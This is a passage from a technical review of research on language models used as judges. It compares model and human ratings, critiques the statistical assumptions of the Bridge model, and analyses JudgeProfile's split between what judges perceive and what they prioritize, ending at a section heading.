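In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three older sets of human ratings. In one, nine computer science students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The other two contain ratings of code summaries and of commit messages, which are developers' notes on what they changed and why. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

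An older judge, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating. The students' alpha with one another was only 0.23, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the median is less noisy than any one student's rating. He and colleagues therefore compared each student with the median of the other eight, which raised human agreement to 0.40. The table uses this kind of baseline throughout.

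| Quality rated | Human baseline | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Best judge in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Commit message: why it changed | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Java summary: adequacy of content | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
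| Java summary: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Java summary: fluency | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The newer models do better than the older judges on some qualities and worse on others, and they do worst on readability and conciseness. Some of this may come from how they use the scale. A judge that ranks every snippet as people do but scores each one a point lower would have a lower alpha, though that error would cancel in a pairwise comparison. TRACE's clarity scores come from GPT-5.1, an earlier model from the same developer as GPT-5.5, so the readability result is still a reason to check those scores against human ones.

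Two methods that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini did much better on readability. CodeVisionary, in which several agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury, which merges the results of different judging strategies, reached 0.46. Neither score differs significantly from the human baseline. But SE-Jury scored −0.19 on the conciseness of Java summaries, so the advantage doesn't extend to every quality.

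Mokhova and colleagues found that models usually chose code that went against their own stated preferences. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal or extensive commenting, and separately between two snippets that fit those descriptions. The two choices matched only 25 to 35 percent of the time.

When GPT-5 mini rated the pairs on the programmers' scale, its ratings had nearly the same overall distribution as theirs, but on a typical pair its rating differed from their average by 1.85 points. On some pairs that differed in computational complexity, it preferred the slower algorithm because the code looked simpler. TRACE found the reverse for completions, where judges put function ahead of readability.

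### Telling judges what developers prefer

Mentioning clarity in the prompt might help a judge that underweights it. Mittal and colleagues tried adding either the full list of criteria or only the one with the judge's largest gap. Naming that one criterion raised GPT-5 mini's consistent accuracy on completions from 62.2 to 65.3 percent but left it almost unchanged on edits, where it went from 53.8 to 53.6 percent. Prometheus 2 improved from 53.6 to 61.6 percent on completions, but its share of inconsistent or unusable verdicts rose from 45 to 58 percent on completions and from 50 to 77 percent on edits. The prompt instructed judges to favor the high end of every criterion unless this conflicted with the user's instruction. It didn't specify how much each criterion should count, so it gave no instruction that would lead a judge that already overweighted function to weight it less.

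Li and colleagues had more success with guidance describing where judges and people differ. They used BigCodeReward, whose human choices come from *BigCodeArena* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared human choices with a judge's verdicts and reasons on a fifth of the data. It then summarized what the judge tended to miss, overemphasize or underemphasize, in general and for categories such as web design and games. Adding this summary to an ordinary judging prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the remaining pairs from 60.4 to 64.4 percent.

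Li and colleagues' method also improved newer judges. Gemma-4-31B, released in 2026, scored 57.7 percent without the method, below the older Qwen model, and 64.5 percent with it, using guidance that Gemma wrote itself.

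## Modeling human and judge ratings in one equation

The comparisons so far estimate how strongly each criterion predicts human verdicts and judge verdicts separately, then take the difference. An alternative is to include the judge's score in the equation for the human ratings and see what else predicts them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical model called Bridge. If people rate long answers higher than the judge's scores predict, in the model this means that the judge gives length too little weight.

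### A shared score and the judge's deviations from it

Bridge assumes that every response, or pair of responses, has a latent human score Z_H, an unobserved number for how much people like it. This score can depend on anything in the prompt and the response, so nobody has to list the qualities behind it. The judge has a latent score too, which is a scaled copy of the human one plus a weighted sum of features:

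Z_J = βZ_H + γ₁X₁ + … + γₖXₖ

The X's take the place of criteria and are features that the judge might weight differently from people, such as word count or the amount of bold text. Each γ is the gap between the judge's weight on a feature and β times the human weight. If one unit of length adds w to the human score, it adds βw + γ to the judge's. A judge with half the human weight on every feature has a β of 0.5 and no gaps, so a difference in noise scale alone doesn't show up as a gap.

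An ordered logit, the ordinal regression described earlier for absolute scores, turns Z_H into the probability of each human rating. The judge's ratings depend on Z_J in the same way, with separate cut points. When raters compare two responses, the three ratings are "first is better", "tie" and "second is better", and each X is the second response's value minus the first's.

Human ratings can therefore vary at random around Z_H. But the equation for Z_J has no error term, so the human score and the features determine the judge's latent score exactly.

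### Fitting the model

Nobody observes Z_H, but the judge's probabilities reveal Z_J, and the equation can be turned around. The fitting has three steps:

1. Find the judge's probability of giving each rating. If the judge answers with a rating alone, the probabilities come directly from the model's output. If it reasons first, the analyst samples many answers and uses the share that ends in each rating. Adding a small constant, such as 0.01, to each probability and rescaling keeps a unanimous judge's score finite.
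2. Convert the probabilities into Z_J. With two possible ratings this is just the log-odds, so an 80 percent chance of preferring the second response gives ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With more ratings, the software searches for the scores and cut points that best reproduce all the probabilities.
3. Fit an ordered logistic regression of the human ratings on Z_J and the features.

If the third step gives Z_J a coefficient of b and a feature a coefficient of c, then β = 1/b and γ = −c/b. If b = 0.8 and c = 0.4 for length, then γ = −0.5. In this example, people's ratings rise with length more than the judge's score accounts for, so the judge's gap on length is negative.

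The standard error of γ comes from the shape of the log-likelihood, as for any logistic weight. The 95 percent interval is γ ± 1.96 × SE, and the p-value for the hypothesis of no gap is

p = 2Φ(−|γ| / SE)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An estimate of −0.54 with a standard error of 0.15 would have an interval from −0.83 to −0.25 and a p-value of 0.0003.

For a judge that reasons before rating, this standard error is valid only if the number of samples per item is much larger than the number of items. Maia Polo and colleagues had 50 samples per item and thousands of items. In their appendix, they derive a larger variance when the two numbers are comparable, so intervals from the simple formula are probably too narrow for those judges.

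### Six judges and 47 features

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Selene 1 Mini and Prometheus 2. The three GPT models gave only a rating, while the other three reasoned before rating. All six are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

One set of human ratings came from BigGen Bench, where annotators score responses from 1 to 5 against a rubric. In the part with English-language human ratings, four models each responded to 695 test items from 77 tasks, giving 2,780 responses. The other set was a random sample of 5,000 single-prompt queries from Chatbot Arena, with each user's choice or tie.

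Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features of the responses. Simple programs computed 38, including length, readability formulas, formatting, and words such as "however". GPT-4o mini scored the other nine, including creativity, clarity and conciseness, without the prompt, so it could not take into account whether the user wanted a creative answer. The appendix also describes a score for factual accuracy, but neither final list includes it, so a gap on accuracy could distort the gaps on correlated features.

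Many features were correlated, so a clustering algorithm grouped them, and each group was replaced by its first principal component, the weighted sum of its features that captures the most variation. The "text length" component, for example, combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. This left 31 standardized features for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure corrected the p-values for multiple tests.

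### Length, creativity and bold text

On Chatbot Arena, three features had significant gaps, and they had them for all six judges:

| Judge | Text length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | +0.50 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | +0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | +0.77 |
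| GPT-4.1 nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | +0.74 |

According to the model, judges value length and creativity less than people do and value bold text more. Suppose people like two responses equally and GPT-4.1 would otherwise have even odds of choosing the second. If the second is longer by one standard deviation, GPT-4.1 chooses it only 37 percent of the time.

Only the length gap also appeared on BigGen Bench, where it ranged from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1 nano. The gaps on creativity and bold text there were all between −0.08 and +0.09, and none was significant after correction. The two groups of people had different jobs, since BigGen Bench's annotators followed a rubric and Arena users chose whatever they liked. (A later section takes up studies that find judges favoring long answers.)

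The judges' instructions may explain part of the Arena result. The prompt for judges that reasoned first asked for concise answers, which gave them a reason to weight length less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT models show the same gap and their prompt did not mention conciseness. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that judges undervalue creativity because nobody told them to value it. The GPT models had no such instruction, but the reasoning prompt told the other three judges to consider creativity "when needed".

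They also had GPT-4o mini divide the Arena queries into technical and non-technical ones. No gap was significant on the technical queries after the correction. They took this as a sign that judges and people differ mainly on subjective content, but noted that the smaller sample has less power. The estimates don't support their interpretation. GPT-4.1's length gap was −0.60 on technical queries and −0.55 on non-technical ones, and its bold text gap was +0.28 and +0.24. Before the correction, the technical length gap was significant at the 5 percent level for every judge.

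When Maia Polo and colleagues refitted the model on a random half of the Arena data, without any correction, they recovered only 46 percent of the gaps that were significant in the full data.

### How shared priorities can produce a gap

The missing error term is a more serious problem. Suppose that people score an answer by adding up its length and its accuracy, both in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. A judge has exactly the same priorities but makes errors, which vary as much as accuracy does:

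human score = length + accuracy

judge score = length + accuracy + error

If two answers both have a judge score of 2, but one is long (length +1) and the other is short (length −1), accuracy and error must add up to 1 for the long answer and 3 for the short one. On average, accuracy makes up half of each sum, so the expected human scores are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the long answer and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for the short one.

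So among answers with the same judge score, people prefer the longer ones. The regression gives the judge's score a coefficient of 0.5 and length a coefficient of 0.5, and Bridge reports a length gap of −0.5/0.5 = −1, even though the judge and the people weight length equally. The false gap grows with the judge's error:

| Error variance (accuracy = 1) | Coefficient on judge's score | Coefficient on length | Bridge's length gap |
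|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −2.00 |

In general, when β is 1 and there is no true gap, the estimate is

false gap = −(human weight) × (variance of the judge's error) / (variance of the quality that the features leave out)

The ordered logit shrinks both coefficients by about the same factor, so their ratio hardly changes. Adding features makes the problem worse, because the more of the human score the features account for, the less the judge's score adds besides error.

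Two separate linear regressions on length would avoid this false gap. The error is unrelated to length, so the slope is 1 for both people and the judge. Regressing the difference between the two scores on length gives the same answer in one step. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on having language models rate second-language writing, uses this check on simulated data and finds that judge scores rise 0.23 points more than human scores for each standard deviation of length. The check requires both raters to use the same scale, since a judge that compresses its scores would show gaps everywhere.

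Error here means anything in the judge's latent score that neither the human score nor the features explain. Part of it is sampling noise, which gives the log-odds a standard error of 0.28 with 50 samples and an even split. More samples would reduce this noise, but not the error that comes from the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt measures only sampling noise, even though results from a single phrasing also depend on which phrasing was chosen. Error can also come from a judge misreading an answer the same way under every phrasing.

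The simulations in the Bridge paper don't include this kind of error. In one, GPT-4o mini supplied both the simulated human ratings and the judge's scores, and the experimenters subtracted a formatting feature from the judge's score. The estimated gap moved by exactly −1.00 each time, but this was guaranteed, because subtracting a feature from Z_J lowers that feature's γ by one for any data. Another simulation makes the relation between the judge's score and the features nonlinear. The estimates hold up well when the nonlinearity is moderate, but the judge's score is still an exact function of the human score and the features.

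An ordinary amount of error could produce the Arena results. If the human weight on length in the example were 0.54 instead of 1, and error still varied as much as accuracy, Bridge would report GPT-4.1's gap of −0.54 even if the judge and the humans had the same priorities. The false gap always has the opposite sign to the human weight, so it would explain all three columns of the table if Arena users like length and creativity and, other things equal, dislike bold text. Regressing the human ratings on the features alone would show whether they do.

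In the same table, the creativity gap is 0.59 to 0.68 times the length gap for all six judges, which also fits this explanation. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute such similarities to biases that judges share because of similar training, but they could also arise because every regression explains the same human ratings. If the judges' scores are all weak measures of quality, each regression will estimate roughly the same leftover human preferences, and dividing these by each judge's own b will produce proportional columns.

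Error of this kind can't make a judge appear to overweight a feature that people value, so a positive gap on such a feature is more reliable evidence than a negative one.

### Reverse regression and imperfect controls

Economists had the same dispute over pay discrimination. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) compares two ways to test for it. Direct regression tests whether men earn more than women with equal qualifications, and reverse regression tests whether men are less qualified than women with equal pay. The two can disagree, as they did in one study of a university's faculty in 1976. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, but they also had about two more publications per five years than women with the same salary. Women therefore looked underpaid in the direct regression, and men looked underpaid in the reverse regression.

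Bridge corresponds to reverse regression, with the judge's score as the salary, the human rating as the measured qualification and the feature as gender. Goldberger shows that when measured qualifications are noisy, reverse regression is unbiased only if salary is an exact function of true productivity and gender. Bridge makes the same assumption by omitting an error term. If salaries also have a random part and men have higher average qualifications, reverse regression understates discrimination in favor of men.

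Direct regression has the opposite bias in this setting, because it controls for a noisy measure of qualifications. In the example with length and accuracy, suppose human ratings also have an error variance of 1. Regressing the judge's score on the human rating and length then gives a false gap of +0.5, while Bridge gives −1. The true gap of zero lies between them. Goldberger derives these bounds for a single measured qualification, which corresponds to a single human rating of each answer. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, cautions that the results do not easily extend to several qualifications. Goldberger also describes a different model of pay in which only reverse regression is biased, so the choice of regression depends on where the noise is.

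Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used the direct form to measure whether judges favor their own answers. They regressed the scores that nine judge models gave on the average of three human raters' scores, with terms for a judge's own answers and for those of related models. As a check, they also added answer length. The judges' scores rose with length, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. They acknowledge that variability among human raters can inflate their estimates of favoritism.

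In psychology, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how badly an imperfect control can mislead, using the link between ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, ice cream sales still significantly predicted deaths in 92 percent of 10,000 simulations. Bridge uses the judge's score in a similar way, with the score corresponding to the heat ratings and length to ice cream sales.

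A larger sample makes the false finding more likely, because the test becomes better at detecting a real leftover association. Significance in thousands of Arena queries therefore does not answer this objection, and neither does a correction for multiple tests.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a structural equation model that includes the control's measurement error. With only one measure of the control, the analyst has to assume its reliability, so they advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. The equivalent for Bridge is to add an error term to Z_J and report how large the error must be before each gap disappears. Running the judge with several phrasings of its prompt would give only a minimum for the error, because it would not reveal mistakes common to every phrasing.

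### Which questions each approach answers

Bridge is well suited to predicting human ratings from a judge's scores. In the example, the best prediction of the human score is half the judge's score plus half the length, so the noisy control does no harm for this purpose. Even without features, and with only 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge improved on the judges' raw probabilities in accuracy, calibration and log loss. Adding features reduced the log loss a little further on both datasets. Two separate regressions can't correct a judge's scores in this way, because neither includes the judge's score as a predictor.

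Bridge can also leave out qualities that human raters and the judge weight in the same proportion, because Z_H already includes them. Leaving them out of separate logistic regressions would shrink the weights on the remaining qualities.

Separate regressions estimate the human's and the judge's weights, while Bridge estimates only the gap between them. GPT-4.1's gap of +0.25 on bold text therefore doesn't show whether bold text raises either rater's scores. Separate regressions also work with plain verdicts, whereas Bridge needs the judge's probabilities or many samples per item. They can also test whether the judge has different priorities without assuming that its scores are free of error.

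*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) puts human and judge scores in one column and predicts them from the grader's identity and properties of the response, rather than conditioning on the judge's score. An interaction between grader and length then measures the length gap, much as in the stacked regression described earlier. The Bayesian version can also estimate how individual graders vary around the human and judge averages. *DIAL* (2026) instead gives each response one latent score for people and a separate one for each judge, and includes a term for display order so that a judge's position bias does not distort its scores. Neither model has to treat the judge's score as an exact function of the human score.

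## Separating what a judge perceives from what it prioritizes

In code completion, TRACE's judges appear to give clarity less weight than developers do. That could happen because a judge attaches little importance to clarity, or because it identifies a different completion as the clearer one. In the `stockSpan` example, a judge that chose the plain loop may have assessed it as easier to read than the version the scorer rated as clearer. Cao and colleagues use "perception" for how a judge compares two responses on each criterion, and "prioritization" for how much each comparison counts in its overall verdict.

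### How a common scorer merges the two

Suppose a human and two judges, P and Q, each compare 100 pairs of responses in which a scorer has rated one response as clearer. The human always agrees with the scorer about clarity and picks the clearer response 80 times. P also picks the response it finds clearer 80 percent of the time, but in 30 pairs it disagrees with the scorer about which response that is. P therefore picks the scorer's clearer response in 56 of the 70 pairs where it agrees with the scorer and in 6 of the other 30, for a total of 62. Q agrees with the scorer about clarity in every pair but also picks the clearer response only 62 times.

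| Rater | Agrees with the scorer about clarity | Clarity weight on the scorer's values | Clarity weight on the rater's own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Judge P | 70% | 0.49 | 1.39 |
| Judge Q | 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Mittal and colleagues regress every rater's verdicts on one scorer's values, which would give P and Q the same gap of −0.90. Regressing each judge's verdicts on its own criterion scores instead gives P the same weight as the human, so only Q has a gap.

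Misperception shrinks a criterion's effect in a simple way. If a judge agrees with the scorer in a share a of the pairs, and its verdict depends on clarity only through its own view of it, then

effect on the scorer's values = effect on the judge's own values × (2a − 1)

P picks the response it finds clearer 60 percentage points more often than the other one. Multiplying 60 by 0.4 gives 24, the difference between 62 and 38.

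The two judges need different fixes. Telling Q to give clarity more weight could correct it completely. The same instruction would do little for P, because P would match the scorer's view in only 70 pairs even if it always picked the response it rated clearer. P needs a definition of clarity, with examples of what people find clear.

The estimated human weight on clarity also shrinks if people and the scorer disagree about how clear a response is. Determining whether a gap between humans and the judge comes from perception or prioritization therefore requires criterion scores from both.

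### Recognizing a cue without using it

Psychologists who study how people judge personality already distinguish detecting a cue from using it, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes when it applies the lens model to language models. With language models, researchers can easily ask about the cue and the verdict in separate conversations, so that neither answer can influence the other.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested separately what 13 models perceive and what they prioritize. In their scenarios, two sources contradict each other and one has a better record of accuracy. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the model's choices changed.

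Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5 percent of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.4 both identified it every time, but the swap moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only 6. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points.

Zhang and colleagues changed one cue at a time, so correlated criteria can't explain these differences. But models may differ much more in how they perceive the clarity of an answer, which is a matter of opinion, than in how they perceive a track record, which is a fact stated in the prompt.

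### JudgeProfile's measurements of perception

JudgeProfile (Cao et al., September 2026) measured both what judges perceive and what they prioritize. It used 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources and tested 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges include Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama and Kimi models, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and also compared the two responses on 87 criteria, which the paper calls attributes. Each criterion was judged in a separate request, once for each order of the responses, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

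The judge was always asked which response had more of a given quality, not which was better, so the list of qualities can include verbosity and humor as well as correctness. A comparison counted only if the judge gave the same definite answer when the order of the two responses was swapped.

Judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of the criterion comparisons analyzed, compared with 91.9 percent for judges who chose the same winner. These figures exclude the two smallest models, which picked whichever response came second about 80 percent of the time. With all 21 judges included, agreement between those who chose different winners falls to 83.6 percent.

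The average hides large differences between criteria. This table covers all 21 judges:

| Criterion | Agreement, same winner (%) | Agreement, different winners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Organization | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Harmfulness | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Clarity | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Strategy quality | 91.0 | 68.4 |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9 | 66.0 |
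| Factual accuracy | 86.9 | 64.2 |

Two judges who disagree about the winner nearly always agree about which response is longer. They agree on correctness in only two thirds of the comparisons, compared with the half expected by chance. Agreement also tends to be lower on the criteria that predict verdicts best, averaging 87.1 percent for the quarter of criteria with the smallest weights and 76.8 percent for the quarter with the largest.

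We would expect the 26-point drop on correctness if judges often choose different winners because they disagree about which answer is right. Influence can also run the other way, through a halo effect, in which a favorable overall impression raises the criterion scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found such an effect in essay scores, and requesting each score separately cut it in half. JudgeProfile used separate requests, so it should have less of a halo effect, but some may remain. This would make a judge's weight on correctness look too large, because the overall impression would be shaping the correctness score.

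Criterion scores are also just model outputs. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) warns that we can't tell from the pattern of a judge's scores which criteria it distinguishes internally.

### What the 85.9 percent leaves out

When two judges chose different winners, both gave a usable answer on only 22 percent of the criterion comparisons. The rest were excluded because at least one judge saw no clear difference or changed its answer when the order changed. For final-answer correctness, the usable share was 10 percent.

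This filter produces much of the apparent consensus on criteria. Cao and colleagues compared agreement on criteria with agreement on overall verdicts for the same pairs of responses. With the filter, the judges agreed on 90.7 percent of criterion comparisons and 77.1 percent of verdicts. When only the first answer to each criterion question was used, the figures were 76.5 and 76.7 percent, so agreement was no longer higher on criteria. The verdicts came from a single order, so they never went through the filter.

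If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, the result reverses, and agreement is lower on criteria (Cohen's kappa of 0.43) than on verdicts (0.49). One judge may see a difference in clarity where another sees none, which is also a difference in perception.

*Autorubric* (2026) gives an agreement figure without such a filter, but for yes-or-no verdicts on single reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on whether a report met a criterion in 78.5 percent of 2,793 cases, with a kappa of 0.53. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini counted the criterion as met and Claude did not. A consistent difference in strictness would partly cancel out in a comparison of two reports.

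Two judges can agree on every usable criterion and still choose different winners. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges both gave usable answers on at least 20 criteria and agreed on all of them. The judges chose different winners in 14.5 percent of these cases, compared with 21.8 percent when they disagreed on at least one criterion. In one case, all 19 judges in the main analysis found the second of two home workout plans more specific, and all 18 with a usable answer found the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner.

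The 14.5 percent figure probably overestimates the disagreement caused by priorities alone, because the judges may also have differed on criteria without usable answers. Requiring 40 shared criteria instead of 20 lowers it to 7.5 percent. Requiring agreement on at least seven of the ten most heavily weighted criteria, with no conflict among those ten, lowers it to 6.1 percent. Stricter requirements also select different pairs, perhaps easier ones, so none of these figures isolates the effect of priorities.

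### Seven people and 23 cases

In JudgeProfile's small human study, seven raters judged 23 cases. Cao and colleagues chose 21 of these because the models disagreed on them, and included the other two as controls. The raters first picked a winner, then compared the responses on two or three criteria, for 55 comparisons in total. On the 21 disputed cases, pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6 percent of the time and on the criterion comparisons 92.8 percent of the time.

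In one case, the question was whether to buy a stand mixer with a tilting head or a lifting bowl. All seven raters found the first answer more concise and the second more vivid and better at storytelling. Three preferred the first, three preferred the second, and one abstained.

In the same cases, the majority of people and the majority of models gave the same answer on 54 of the 55 criterion comparisons, and people were evenly split on the other one. But the two majorities picked the same winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where people had a majority. For example, when a user made a pun about stolen lamps, both groups found one reply funnier and the other more empathetic, but most models preferred the funnier one while most people preferred the more empathetic one.

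This suggests that people and models can see the same qualities and value them differently, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The models were close to evenly split on most of the disputed cases, so their majority could easily have gone the other way. Excluding the two controls, the majorities match in 11 of 20 cases. The researchers also picked the criteria for each case, and most describe something easy to see, such as conciseness or humor. Final-answer correctness and clarity each appear only once, both times in a control, so the study hardly tests the qualities on which models disagree most.

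*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar case with experts. Three human examiners and three language models graded an answer from a Thai bar exam, and all six noted the same missing citation in their comments. One examiner put the answer in a low band of the rubric, the other two put it in a high band, and the models put it in the middle. The rules didn't specify how much to deduct for the omission.

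### Stable priorities that differ between judges

To estimate what each of the 19 judges prioritizes, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to that judge's verdicts, using its own scores on the 87 criteria as predictors. They then correlated the sets of weights. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so a difference in noise scale alone doesn't lower it.

Fitting the weights separately on two halves of the data shows how reproducible they are. After the usual correction for the smaller samples, this split-half reliability ranges from 0.911 to 0.986. Different judges' weights correlate at 0.609 on average. Estimation error can't explain most of this disagreement, because the estimated weights correlated at 0.944 in a simulation that gave every judge the same true weights.

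They also refitted every judge on shared criterion scores, using the majority answer of the 19 judges on each comparison. The weights then correlated at 0.575 and predicted the judges' verdicts about as well, with 82.0 percent accuracy instead of 82.2 percent.

The result on shared scores doesn't isolate prioritization because, with any common scorer, a judge that misperceives clarity will get a low weight on it, as P did. The result does rule out the possibility that the weights differ only because each judge gave usable scores on different criteria. The two results together make a better case for different priorities than either does alone.

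Another test suggests that what a judge perceives matters more than what it prioritizes. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's weights but substituted other criterion scores, accuracy in predicting the judge's verdicts fell from 82.2 to 73.9 percent. When they kept the scores but substituted Qwen3.5-27B's weights, accuracy fell only to 79.9 percent. They caution that the two changes differ in size, because the first replaces the scores on every pair and the second replaces 87 weights.

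Individual weights also need careful interpretation because the list contains near-duplicates, such as depth, detail level and explanatory depth, and the ridge penalty divides the weight among them. The broader contrasts are easier to interpret. On shared scores, Gemma-4-31B gives instruction adherence more weight than correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gives empathy more weight than correctness.

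### Refitting only the weights

If a judge's criterion scores are good but its priorities are wrong, changing the weights should be enough to correct its judgments. Cao and colleagues tested this by fitting new weights to each source's reference labels without changing the model or its criterion scores. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the labeled pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

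One source, RM-Bench, contributed a gain of 29 points. Each of its pairs contrasts a plain, correct response with an elaborate, wrong one, so the regression could learn to prefer whichever response was plainer. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, refitting lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points, and Kimi-K3's accuracy fell from 93.5 to 80.5 percent.

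Some of the gain may come from the procedure rather than the new weights. The weighted sum uses 174 requests per pair and drops order-dependent answers, while the original verdict comes from one request and counts as wrong if it is unusable. On a set of summaries, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 33.7 percent, well below chance, to 61.1 percent. Much of that improvement probably comes from replacing ties or unusable verdicts with a definite choice. A weighted sum with weights fitted to the judge's own verdicts would be a better baseline because it would use the same criterion scores.

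Instead of refitting, one can fine-tune the model on the labels or name the important criteria in its prompt. Cao and colleagues compared all three methods on four judges. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. In the prompt, they named the six criteria with the largest weights in each source's labels. The table gives each method's accuracy on the same 11,765 test pairs.

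| Method | Labels per source | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Refitted weights | 256 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning | All | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Refitted weights | All | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Six criteria in the prompt | All | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
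| Refitted weights, same six criteria | All | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

With 256 labels per source, refitting the weights beats fine-tuning on all four judges. On three of them, refitting with 32 labels beats fine-tuning with 256. With all 35,156 training labels, fine-tuning wins on three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Fine-tuning can change how a judge perceives responses or let its priorities depend on the question, while refitting can do neither because it uses one fixed set of weights per source. Each fine-tuning result comes from a single run, so small differences could be chance.

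Naming six criteria in the prompt improved all four judges, but refitting the weights on the same six did better on three and about equally well on Qwen3.5-27B. The prompt didn't specify how much each criterion should count. On Qwen3.5-4B, the prompt raised accuracy by 3 points but moved the judge's weights further from those that best fit the labels (cosine similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.54). The other three judges' weights moved closer. An instruction about criteria may change what a judge perceives as well as what it prioritizes, and Cao and colleagues suggest testing this by asking for the criterion scores again under the new prompt.

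### From disagreement between judges to human-judge gaps

Most of JudgeProfile compares models with one another, and Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that models can agree because they make the same mistakes. High agreement among judges about clarity therefore doesn't mean that people would find the same response clearer.

Only nine of the 17 sources have human reference labels; two have labels from models, and six are benchmarks. On the nine human-labeled sources, refitting raises average agreement with the labels from 62.3 to 67.0 percent. The remaining disagreements, about a third of the verdicts, could come from perception, missing criteria, priorities that change with the question, or inconsistency in the human labels.

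The qualities that earn a preferred label also differ between sources. Picking the more verbose response matches 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, which come from a model, but 27 percent of those in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark. Weights that correct a judge for one source could make it worse on another.

An improvement after refitting also doesn't prove that the judge had the wrong priorities. Judge P in the first example gives clarity the same importance as the human does but misperceives it. The human picks the response that P finds clearer in 62 of the 100 pairs, so refitting P to the human's verdicts would cut its clarity weight from 1.39 to 0.49. The new weight is lower because P's clarity scores are a poor guide to what the human finds clear. With more criteria, refitting could also shift weight to another criterion whose scores happen to match the human's view of clarity more closely.

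To find out which explanation fits GPT-5's clarity gap of −0.50 on completions, researchers could ask GPT-5 and several developers which completion in each pair is clearer, separately from their overall verdicts. If GPT-5 agrees with developers about clarity as often as they agree with one another, misperception is an unlikely cause. If it agrees much less often, regressing each rater's verdicts on that rater's own clarity scores would show how much of the gap remains.

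## What has been found for chat, court and credit decisions

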